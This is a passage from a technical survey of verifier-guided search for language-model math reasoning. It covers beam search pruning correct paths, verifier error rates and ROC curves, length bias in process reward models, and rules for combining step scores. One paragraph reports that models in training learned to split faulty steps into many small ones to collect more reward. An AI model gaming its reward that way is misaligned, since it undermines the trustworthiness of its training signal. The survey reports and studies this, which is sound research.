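| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The penalty helped most on the hardest problems and made little difference on easy ones, whereas separate subtrees helped mainly on easy and medium problems. In these tests, plain PRM beam search became more accurate on all four benchmarks when the budget rose from 16 to 64, even on grade-school problems. Larger budgets might have lowered its accuracy, since Hugging Face's subtrees outperformed it at large budgets. Joo and Klabjan also scored each solution by the average of its step scores rather than by its last step score, so their search may have favored solutions with different mistakes.

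## Verifiers that discard every correct path

Once a search has pruned every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, it can no longer find that answer. To measure the effect of this pruning, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which prunes nothing, in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*.

### Ahead at one solution, behind at 32

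The researchers used two small open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, to generate solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH. They had trained both models further on each benchmark. Each search used either a value model or a process reward model (PRM) as its verifier. Unlike Snell and colleagues' PRM, this one scored only the correctness of the latest step.

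The search sampled eight next steps for each partial solution it kept. With a beam width of 32, it chose from 256 candidates per round and returned 32 finished solutions. Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of these solutions with that of 32 independent samples.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points when each method returned one solution. It was behind by the time each returned 16, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Search with the value model lost its lead on MATH at four solutions and ended about 20 points behind.

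This comparison gives each method the same number of finished solutions, which favors the search. A search that returns one solution picks the best of eight candidates at every step, so much of its early lead may come from extra computation. At 32 solutions, the search performed worse despite still having that advantage.

The table shows how far search was ahead of repeated sampling (or behind it) in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems.

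| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

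To test the verifiers on unfamiliar problems, the researchers left the whole difficulty level out of training. The value model's losses at 32 grew by 6.5 and 8.9 points. The PRM's losses grew by only one or two points, but they were already very large, perhaps because its training data was noisy and lacked some labels.

In another test, the beam width stayed at 8 while the number of candidates rose. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it fell. The search always returned eight solutions, so the extra candidates only increased the number the verifier selected from.

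### Generated, then pruned

A search may fail because it never produced a correct path, or because it produced one and discarded it. To distinguish these cases, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the value model, a beam width of 8 and 64 candidates per round. They had the generator complete every partial path 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a path as valid if any completion reached the right answer.

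Yu and colleagues attributed a failed search to selection if, in some round, valid paths existed and the search kept none of them. Selection accounted for 84% to 89% of failed searches on GSM8K, 77% to 80% on MATH and 81% to 84% on the unfamiliar problems. This happened mostly in the rounds with the smallest share of valid candidates. They did not report the length of the discarded paths, so it is unclear whether the value model gave longer paths lower scores.

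These percentages probably overstate how often the verifier is at fault. Suppose that on a very hard problem, a completion from any candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. At least one of the 896 completions from the 56 discarded candidates would succeed 59% of the time, compared with only 12% for the 128 completions from the eight survivors. The method would often record a selection failure even though all the candidates were equally good.

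Random selection is a fairer baseline, and one remedy that Yu and colleagues tried comes close to it. They sampled which candidates to keep, with weights proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature). If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate has only about 1.1 times the weight of the worst at a temperature of 10. This near-random sampling kept at least one valid path more often than the value model's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both unfamiliar sets.

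So the value model's ranking was worse at keeping a correct path than almost no ranking. One likely reason is that the candidates it ranked highest resembled each other, as in the search trees that Hugging Face's researchers examined. However, the experiment covered only single rounds of selection. A whole search with almost no ranking would differ little from repeated sampling, and would also lose the early lead.

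Small losses per round also compound. A search with a 95% chance of keeping a correct path in each round has only about a 60% chance of still having one after ten rounds. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* addresses the same concern, that seemingly harmless verifier errors can grow into catastrophic failures during generation.

### What coverage leaves out

Most users need one answer, not a set of solutions that includes a correct one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that coverage is the right measure where a program can check every candidate, as in formal theorem proving.

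Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a correct answer for 98% of the MATH problems tested, while the accuracy of majority voting over those samples stayed near 43%.

Snell and colleagues found that beam search helped most on fairly hard problems. The apparent conflict may arise because they graded one final answer per problem, whereas coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. If each sample is correct with probability 0.05, then 32 samples contain a correct one 81% of the time, but around 30 of the 32 are wrong, so a vote will often miss the correct answer. Repeated sampling's large lead in coverage on hard problems may therefore consist mainly of correct solutions that nobody could have identified.

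### False positives and false negatives

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong solution and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that these errors affect best-of-n differently when the verifier only accepts or rejects and the samples are independent.

Let p be the share of samples that are correct, T the share of correct samples that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong samples that it accepts. With many samples, some will almost certainly pass, and best-of-n returns one of those at random. Its accuracy then approaches the share of accepted samples that are correct:

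ceiling = p × T ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

Suppose p, the chance that a sample is correct, is 0.2. With a verifier that accepts every correct solution and a fifth of the wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed 56%, however many samples the program draws. If the verifier instead rejects every wrong solution and four fifths of the correct ones, accuracy can approach 100%. It accepts only 4% of samples, but there is a 93% chance that it accepts at least one of 64.

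The two verifiers differ this sharply only because each makes one kind of error. When F is above zero, the ceiling depends on the ratio of T to F, so false negatives lower it too. A verifier with both faults would accept a fifth of the correct solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones, which is no better than chance.

False negatives also do immediate harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar reports that on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software issues, adding a language model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when agents had one attempt per issue. The verifier rejected correct fixes, and the agents had no second attempt.

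Current PRMs mostly err by accepting wrong steps. On PRMBench, which tests how well PRMs judge individual reasoning steps, Agrawal and colleagues found that a widely used Qwen PRM accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to training data. In PRM800K, a common dataset, 73% of the labelled steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are correct, because a single mistake makes a solution wrong even if many of its steps are right.

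Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of next steps that follow the same opening, teaching it to score the right step above the wrong one. Some of the wrong steps are taken from later in the same solution, so they may be true but come too early. The training lowered the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. If these rates held for whole solutions and p were 0.2, the ceiling would rise from about 26% to 32%.

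Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 22% for beam search and 33% for best-of-n, but their MATH tests used only 100 problems. The trade-off is less clearly worthwhile on ProcessBench, which tests whether a process reward model can find the first wrong step. The combined score rose slightly on grade-school problems (81.8 to 82.4) and fell on olympiad problems (66.7 to 64.8).

### The ROC curve

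A verifier that gives graded scores has no single pair of error rates, because the rates depend on the threshold the user sets for acceptance. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots T against F for every threshold. It runs from the point where the verifier accepts nothing (both are 0) to the point where it accepts everything (both are 1), and it is a straight diagonal line if the verifier does no better than chance.

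Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given problem, this curve and p together determine the accuracy of both best-of-n and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling draws solutions one at a time and returns the first that passes the threshold, so its accuracy is the ceiling above and its average cost is:

average samples = 1 ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

This example again uses p = 0.2, with two verifiers that score solutions as low, medium or high. They differ only in how they divide solutions between medium and high.

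| Accepted scores | T | F | Accuracy | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Medium and high, either verifier | 0.90 | 0.40 | 36% | 2.0 |
| High only, verifier A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 56% | 5.6 |
| High only, verifier B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 85% | 9.4 |

The two verifiers give the same accuracy at two samples per answer, but with stricter thresholds A levels off at 56% while B reaches 85%. Accuracy at small budgets depends on the upper right of the ROC curve, where the verifier accepts nearly everything. At large budgets it depends on the curve's slope at the origin, where only the highest scores pass, and that slope is 5 for A and 22.5 for B. Dorner and colleagues therefore conclude that results at small budgets generally cannot predict results at large ones.

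Best-of-n draws on the whole curve. It fails when a wrong solution scores higher than all n − 1 others, which gives:

accuracy = 1 − n × (1 − p) × ∫ R^(n−1) dF

Here R is the share of all samples that the verifier rejects at the given threshold, and the integral runs over F from 0 to 1. With verifier A, best-of-6 is right 46% of the time, while rejection sampling is right 56% of the time and uses slightly less compute on average. Best-of-16 reaches 54%, and both methods have the same limit. Rejection sampling is never worse at equal average compute if the curve bends steadily downwards, meaning that a higher score always indicates a better chance of being correct. But the compute it uses varies from run to run, and it is harder to run in parallel.

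The same condition determines when best-of-n can over-optimise on a single problem with right and wrong answers. More samples can lower accuracy only if solutions in some range of scores are correct less often than solutions in a lower range. Noisier scores for wrong candidates, which could explain Dalal and colleagues' losses, would create such a range.

In tests on individual GSM8K questions, the formulas closely matched the measured accuracy. But Dorner and colleagues used the same 1,000 responses to draw each curve and to simulate the search, so the match shows that the algebra is right more than that the formulas can forecast. Results on the full GSM8K test set are better evidence of forecasting. Two Qwen3 verifiers of different sizes performed equally well there with few samples but differently with more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found, across 144 pairings of generator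 and verifier, that error rates from one round of checking predicted the gain from rejection sampling, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

### When larger pools help the verifier

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that having more candidates helped the verifier. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 responses to each question and checked each response up to 50 times. For each check, it rewrote the response as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and looked for errors. When the leading responses had nearly equal scores, it compared them in pairs.

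This procedure solved 8 of 15 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while majority voting solved 4. It solved 97 of 140 logic puzzles, compared with 75 for majority voting, and 467 of 500 MATH problems, compared with 460. These are single runs, and the AIME set is tiny. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 responses gave the same wrong answer and only one was correct. The correct response scored 98%, and none of the 124 scored above 36%.

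Zhao and colleagues then looked only at questions with at least one correct response. On these, the verifier's accuracy rose as the pool grew, even though it had more wrong responses to rule out. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to include a correct response that is also rigorous and clearly written, and therefore easier to verify.

Depending on its ROC curve, the same verifier can become better or worse at picking a correct solution as the pool grows. When a correct solution exists, best-of-n with verifier B picks one 72% of the time from a pool of 6 and 85% of the time from a pool of 64. With verifier A, the figure drops from 62% to 56%. A larger pool helps if the verifier's very highest scores reliably go to correct solutions.

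Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that as the number of samples grew, trained reward models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than majority voting did. The wrong answers with the highest scores were usually ones that the generator had given only a few times. The researchers suspect that such rare answers differ too much from the reward models' training data. Fifty written checks per response may verify answers better than one pass through a reward model, but Zhao and colleagues put their cost at about $650 per AIME question, or $200 with a cheaper first screening.

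Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, they also regard rejecting correct responses as generally more damaging than accepting wrong ones. On the AIME problem with one correct response among 200, either error could have prevented success. A single false negative would have removed the only right answer, and a false-positive rate of 1% would have let through about two of the 199 wrong ones.

### Relying less on the verifier

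Snell and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer, which protects against choosing a rare wrong answer with one very high score. In Li and colleagues' tests on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B, this method raised best-of-n accuracy from 65% to 67% with an outcome verifier but lowered it from 61% to 60% with a PRM.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use the verifier during generation but leave its decisions partly to chance. For each step of a trace, the program does the following:

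1. Sample a candidate step from the generator.
2. Multiply a PRM's score for the step by a second model's estimate of the chance of eventual success, and raise the product to a power α.
3. Accept the step with that probability, or return to the start.
4. After five rejections, draw one of the five at random, with better scores weighted more heavily.

The program builds five traces separately in this way and takes a majority vote. Because no trace can replace another, one overrated step cannot spread to all five.

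The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The average covers two mathematics benchmarks and one each for science, common sense and logic.

| Method | MATH | Average of five | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, PRM scores | 77.4% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
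| Beam search and vote, predicted success | 79.0% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Random acceptance and vote, α = 10 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search guided by PRM scores used over 30 times as many tokens as a single sample and was less accurate on average. It did well on MATH, the source of the PRM's training problems, and badly on science and common-sense questions. On samples of 100 problems, its accuracy on MATH did not fall as the budget grew, but its accuracy began to fall at a beam width of about 3 on science questions and 5 on olympiad problems. Yu and colleagues also found larger losses on unfamiliar problems.

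Part of the new method's advantage comes from using two scores. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave beam search both scores and a final vote, it averaged 60.8%, leaving 2.3 points of the advantage to random acceptance and separate traces. The procedure is also less random than it sounds. At α = 10, a step with a combined score of 0.72 has only a 4% chance of acceptance, and about two thirds of steps were chosen by the final weighted draw after five rejections. That draw is about 40 times as likely to pick a step scoring 0.72 as one scoring 0.5.

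A verifier that errs in a consistent direction can also make this method fail. In one example, the question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page between "parrot" and "property". The generator's plain majority vote was yes, which is correct. The PRM gave higher scores to traces that considered whether pink is related in meaning to parrots and property, and the guided traces ended with the answer no.

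Testing the verifier first on problems with known answers would catch some of these cases. Iyengar used small labelled samples to choose the number of attempts and the acceptance threshold, and came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting tested. For the software fixes, the best choice on the sample was no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

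## Verifiers that prefer longer or shorter reasoning

Replacing one verifier with another can nearly double the computation a search uses. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared searches guided by different process reward models (PRMs). With the same generator and budget, searches guided by one PRM consistently used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by another. The budget sets only the number of candidates per round, so a search that favors long steps or keeps adding steps uses more tokens.

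### Short and long training solutions

The RLHFlow group built both PRMs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained one on solutions generated by a version of Mistral 7B and the other on solutions generated by DeepSeekMath 7B. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

| | Mistral solutions | DeepSeek solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per solution | 236.9 | 333.1 |
| Tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 |
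| Steps per solution | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Search used more tokens with the PRM trained on the longer DeepSeek solutions than with the Mistral PRM. In one example, the Mistral PRM gave high scores to short responses and the search ended with a wrong answer, while the DeepSeek PRM led to a correct answer with more tokens. But with the same generator, search guided by either PRM did relatively poorly, and sometimes worse than majority voting, so the example doesn't show that the DeepSeek PRM was reliable.

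Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data may have caused the difference. The shared base model can't explain it, but the two sets of solutions probably also differ in style and kinds of mistakes. The DeepSeek solutions were 41% longer, while the searches used almost 100% more tokens, so if training length is the cause, the search must amplify its effect. The token counts also presumably include discarded candidates, so they don't directly measure the length of the returned solutions. A better test would train two PRMs on short and long solutions to the same problems, written by the same model.

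Leniency is another possible cause. *PRMBench* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek PRM and one other PRM correctly classified more than 95% of correct steps but only about 17% of incorrect ones. A PRM that accepts almost every step is unlikely to give a superfluous one a low score.

### The same steps in more words

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly. They lengthened each step of existing solutions, either by repeating it or by having a DeepSeek model reword it. The number of steps and any mistakes stayed the same. In a manual check of 300 reworded passages, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The longer versions consistently received higher scores.

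This is stronger evidence of length bias than a correlation between score and length, because only the wording changed and correctness stayed the same. Correct solutions to a problem may be longer than wrong ones, and then even a perfect verifier would give longer solutions higher scores.

Their remedy, CoLD, adds a small second model, the bias estimator, which learns to predict the part of a score that comes from length. Its input has random noise added to the tokens, which makes the meaning harder to use. In the full version, the researchers train the PRM and the estimator together. The training discourages correlation between the PRM's score and step length, and encourages it for the estimator. The corrected score of a step is:

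corrected score = b × (s − c) − α × tokens in the step

Here s is the PRM's score, b is the estimator's output on a scale from 0 to 1, and c and α are constants. Suppose a short and a long version of a step both have s = 0.9, but b is 0.25 for the short version and 0.35 for the long one. With c = 1.1, a value that worked well for several generators, the first term is −0.05 for the short version and −0.07 for the long one, so the long version loses its advantage.

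The choice of c matters more than one would expect from the formula. With c = 0.7, the same two versions get +0.05 and +0.07, so the correction favors the longer one. Even so, this setting was the most accurate for one of the three generators.

### Selected lengths and the missing baseline

In the main test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. The program gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step and returned the solution with the highest score.

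| Scoring | Accuracy | Tokens in selected solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8% | 556 |
| Full CoLD | 49.2% | 313 |
| CoLD without the token penalty | 48.2% | 495 |
| CoLD with the PRM left unchanged | 48.0% | 370 |

Zheng and colleagues don't give the average length of the unselected solutions. Eight of the 16 candidates are original solutions, and the other eight are deliberately lengthened versions of them. The program therefore chooses among only eight distinct lines of reasoning, each in a short and a long version.

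Suppose the originals average 320 tokens and the long versions 640. If a scorer chose the long version 74% of the time, its selections would average about 557 tokens. If it always chose the original, they would average 320. Under these invented but plausible lengths, avoiding the artificial versions could account for the whole reduction from 556 to 313 tokens. The result shows that CoLD removes a preference for added words, but not how much it would shorten a set of natural samples.

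Full CoLD must have chosen different lines of reasoning on at least some of the 22 additional problems it solved, because a solution and its longer version nearly always have the same answer. Most of this gain in accuracy remained without the token penalty, but three quarters of the reduction in length disappeared. The penalty was only 0.0001 per token, so 40 extra tokens lowered a step's score by 0.004. It could change the choice only when scores were close, as they often are for two versions of the same solution.

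The accuracy gain also varied between generators. It was 0.2 points for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 1.0 for MuggleMath-13B, although the selected solutions became shorter for both. Among two much stronger models, the gain was 5.2 points for Qwen3-Next-80B and 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and the selected solutions were about 30% shorter.

With a stronger penalty of α = 0.1, a thousand times the usual value, the selected Llama solutions averaged 223 tokens and accuracy fell to 38.8%. At that strength, length dominates the score, so the method comes close to choosing the solution with the shortest steps.

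### The expected shift in length

The earlier formula for how much best-of-n changes the average length follows from writing a solution's length in terms of its score. Let z be the score in standard deviations above the generator's average for that problem. If score and length are jointly normal, then:

length = μ + r × σ × z + remainder

Here μ is the mean length across samples, σ is its standard deviation, and r is the correlation earlier written as ρ. The remainder averages zero and is independent of z. Best-of-n looks only at the score, so it picks the candidate with the largest z and leaves the average remainder at zero. That largest z averages e(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so:

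expected length of the selected solution = μ + r × σ × e(n)

With r = 0.3, σ = 150 tokens and n = 16, the shift is 0.3 × 150 × 1.766, or about 79 tokens. The table gives the shift in tokens for σ = 150.

| Candidates | e(n) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 15 | 46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 26 | 79 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 35 | 105 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 42 | 127 |

The shift grows slowly with n. Going from 16 candidates to 256 takes 16 times as much computation but increases the shift by only 60%. The formula is only approximate when scores or lengths are far from normally distributed, as they probably are in a pool that is half originals and half lengthened versions.

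The correlation has to be measured among answers to the same prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* for five reward models that score whole responses, with 64 candidates per prompt. The correlation averaged 0.10 in absolute value on general instructions and 0.076 on grade-school mathematics. With σ = 150, these values give shifts of about 35 and 27 tokens. Correlations across different prompts can be much larger, such as 0.61 for an older reward model based on DeBERTa, but they partly reflect which prompts draw long answers.

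These reward models also differed in the direction of their length bias. Fein and colleagues compared how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise (about 171 words) and when it was verbose (about 477). The DeBERTa model did better when the correct answer was verbose, but several newer models did worse. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove the old bias toward longer answers had overcorrected it. Designers therefore can't assume that a verifier favors longer answers, or that training against one length bias will leave it unbiased.

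Selection at every step can produce a much larger shift. Suppose a solution has nine steps whose lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 50 tokens. The length of the whole solution then has a standard deviation of √9 × 50 = 150 tokens. If a program picks the best of 16 candidates for each step, with r = 0.3 each time, the shifts add up:

9 × 0.3 × 50 × 1.766 = 238 tokens

Best-of-16 over whole solutions would add only 79. Selecting at each step adds more by a factor of the square root of the number of steps, because it shifts every step's length in the direction the scorer favors, while independent variations in step length partly cancel within a whole solution. The calculation assumes that selection leaves the number of steps unchanged. A beam search that keeps several candidates per round selects less strongly, so its shift would be smaller.

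### Combining the scores of the steps

The rule that combines a PRM's step scores into one number can also make it favor short or long solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Pengfei Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The first two rows below use that example, and the other two extend it. The geometric mean is the product raised to the power of one over the number of steps.

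| Version | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.90 |
| Third step deleted | 0.648 | 0.865 | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.90 |
| Third step split into two steps of 0.85 | 0.468 | 0.859 | 0.80 | 0.860 | 0.90 |
| Four empty steps of 0.95 added at the end | 0.369 | 0.883 | 0.70 | 0.888 | 0.95 |

Multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions and can reward missing work, because deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product, even if the argument needs that step. A sound solution with 20 steps that each score 0.97 has a product of 0.54. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.97 and one at 0.65 ranks higher, with a product of 0.58.

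When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding empty steps with high scores doesn't raise it, but long solutions tend to score lower. If each sound step has an independent 5% chance of receiving a mistakenly low score, a solution of five sound steps has a 77% chance of avoiding any such score, while a solution of 20 has only a 36% chance. Splitting a doubtful step can raise the minimum if the process reward model (PRM) scores each part higher than the whole step.

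Using the mean step score rewards adding steps with little content, because any step that scores above the current average raises it. Extra steps also dilute a mistake's effect on the score, much as they did in *ScalePRM*, where models were rewarded for the share of correct steps. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found a related effect when ranking models by their average step score. The lowest-ranked model scored about 77% of the top score, because valid steps earned credit even in flawed solutions. The geometric mean has the same weakness, though low scores pull it down more.

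The last step's score doesn't depend directly on the number of steps. It can be high when a solution ends confidently after skipping work or repeating its closing lines, as in the very short and repetitive solutions that Snell and colleagues described.

These calculations hold the other scores fixed, but a PRM scores each step in context. If a necessary step is missing, the PRM may give later steps lower scores, which can cancel the benefit of the deletion. Pengfei Zheng measured the combined effect with seven PRMs and pools of 32 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. He deleted one necessary step from a solution without changing its final answer, replaced another candidate in the pool with the edited version, and checked whether the selection changed.

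The selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points and ranged from 0.7 to 26.7. The product was also less stable than the minimum and the last step, by 10.1 and 12.7 points on average. The PRM scores partly reflected the missing work, since deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one.

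For a widely used Qwen PRM, the differences were small and could be due to chance. With cases where the replacement had removed a previous winner excluded, the selection changed on 17 of 302 MATH-500 problems under the product and 11 under the geometric mean.

### Similar accuracy from different solutions

The choice of combining rule can change which solutions are selected much more than it changes accuracy. With the same Qwen PRM and unedited pools, the product chose a correct answer for 372 of 500 MATH-500 problems and the geometric mean for 369. The two rules picked different solutions on 216 problems, and on 149 of these both solutions were correct.

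Other comparisons also found small differences in accuracy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem gave 78.2% with the product of the step scores and 77.6% with the minimum, when neutral steps counted as good. The paper used the product and counted neutral steps as good, while noting that the product slightly disfavors solutions with more steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the product and the last step's score differed by at most one point on average for each of four generators.

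The difference can be larger for a weaker PRM. Liu and colleagues used Skywork-PRM-7B to choose the highest-scoring solution to each MATH-500 problem. Accuracy was 83.0% when they scored solutions by the minimum step score, 84.4% by the last step's score and 85.8% by the mean. With a weighted vote, the three accuracies were within half a point of each other.

The best rule for combining step scores depends partly on what the PRM's scores mean. If the PRM was trained on human labels of whether each step is right or wrong, a rule can catch an early mistake only if it uses the early scores. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that using only the last step's score worked poorly for such PRMs and much better for PRMs whose labels came from sampled continuations. Scores from the latter already estimate the chance of eventual success, so multiplying them across steps counts the same risk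 of failure several times.

A rule meant to find the weakest step in a solution can end up mostly judging the final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that many existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final answer step. For those solutions, the minimum score and the last step's score are the same number.

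### Longer steps and more steps

A solution of 300 tokens may have three steps of 100 tokens or ten of 30. CoLD's experiment changed only the length of the steps, and the deletions in StrictPRMBench mainly changed their number. A verifier could give longer steps higher scores while the rule that combines those scores favors solutions with fewer steps, and total length might then hardly change.

Of the two RLHFlow training sets, DeepSeek's had 25% longer steps and about 12% more steps per solution, so step length accounts for roughly two thirds of the difference in total length. Liu and colleagues describe a bias towards longer steps, but their comparison cannot separate it from a preference for more steps.

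CoLD subtracts its length penalty from each step's score and then takes the minimum as the solution's score, so the penalty matters only in the step that ends up with the lowest score. Adding ten short steps to a solution would not lower its score, as long as none of them scored below the existing minimum. A penalty on total tokens would penalize these additions, but also solutions that need many steps.

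Training experiments confirm that the number of steps can grow by itself. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), the reward covered all the work before the first mistake. Models learned to split a large faulty step into many small ones, most of them correct, so more of the text earned a reward. Not rewarding the end of the correct part greatly reduced the number of steps. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) notes that a shorter response can contain more steps than a longer one, and therefore penalizes steps instead of tokens. Both results come from training, whereas a search can choose such solutions only if the generator already writes them.

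### Guidance from a larger model's probabilities

One way to take step length out of the comparison is to score pieces of equal length. In June 2026, Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, introduced a method called chunk-level guided generation, which needs no trained verifier:

1. A small model samples k possible continuations of 20 tokens each.
2. A larger model computes the average log-probability of each continuation without writing anything itself.
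3. In the contrastive version, the program subtracts the small model's own average log-probability.
4. The program keeps the continuation with the highest score and repeats until the solution ends.

Subtracting the small model's log-probability from the large model's lowers the ranking of predictable filler. Suppose a stock phrase has an average log-probability of −0.10 under the large model and −0.12 under the small one, while a useful calculation has −0.40 and −0.90. The phrase ranks higher on the large model's probability alone, but the calculation ranks higher on the contrastive score, with 0.50 against 0.02 for the phrase.

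The researchers compared the contrastive version with a search guided by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which chose among whole reasoning steps. Both methods used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the generator and eight candidates per choice. Qwen2.5-32B was the larger model. The table gives the average number of tokens before the final answer.

| Problems | Small model, greedy | Large model, greedy | PRM search | Contrastive guidance |
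|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 159 | 164 | 311 | 173 |
| MATH | 652 | 385 | 589 | 492 |
| Minerva Math | 651 | 464 | 773 | 524 |
| AMC23 | 906 | 618 | 911 | 737 |
| AIME24 | 1,091 | 729 | 925 | 884 |

PRM search produced traces 5% to 80% longer than contrastive guidance did across the five datasets. Contrastive guidance's accuracy was within one point of PRM search on GSM8K and MATH and two to eight points higher on the other three, although two of those, AMC23 and AIME24, have only 40 and 30 problems.

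GSM8K provides the clearest evidence of padding. The small model alone solved 55.6% of the problems with 159 tokens. PRM search solved 86.0% but nearly doubled the length of the trace, to 311 tokens. Contrastive guidance solved 85.7% with 173 tokens, so most of that added length was not needed to reach similar accuracy.

On MATH and AIME24, however, PRM search produced shorter traces than the small model did alone. The same PRM can therefore lengthen solutions to some problems and shorten solutions to others. Greedy decoding is an imperfect baseline, because both searches sampled their candidates at random. A small model decoding greedily may get stuck in repetition on hard problems, which would inflate its average length. Choosing randomly among the same candidates would be a fairer baseline.

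Chegini and Feizi attribute the shorter traces to the larger model, which usually solves problems in fewer tokens and passes on some of this brevity. But their method also scores 20-token continuations, while PRM search scores whole steps, which vary in length. A PRM that scores wordy steps higher can select an 80-token step over a 30-token one, but it can't favor longer candidates when all of them are 20 tokens long. Testing the PRM on continuations of equal length would show how much of the difference in trace length comes from the scorer.

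The researchers chose fixed lengths because the larger model gave longer steps a higher average probability, even after length normalisation. They found this by scoring the first two steps of one solution per problem, so their comparison mixes steps from different problems. This comparison shows that step length and probability are related, but not how strongly the bias would affect a choice between two continuations of the same solution.

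## Choosing the shortest of several reasoning traces

A program can deliberately rank reasoning traces by length, although a verifier's preference for long or short solutions is usually an unwanted bias. Returning the shortest of n traces is best-of-n with length as the score, and it needs neither a verifier nor token probabilities. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on four open reasoning models in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*.

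Twenty responses were sampled for each question, and any that had not finished reasoning within 32,768 tokens were excluded. The table gives accuracy on 90 competition mathematics problems, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Generator | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
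| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The largest accuracy gap between the shortest and longest traces is 34.5 percentage points, for Nemotron. A random trace is a fairer baseline, since nobody would deliberately choose the longest. Choosing the shortest trace instead of a random one raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points. The smallest gain, for QwQ, amounts to two problems out of 90. On one of the three competitions, QwQ's shortest traces were less accurate than random ones (66.7% against 72.3%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.0.

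### Stopping when the first traces finish

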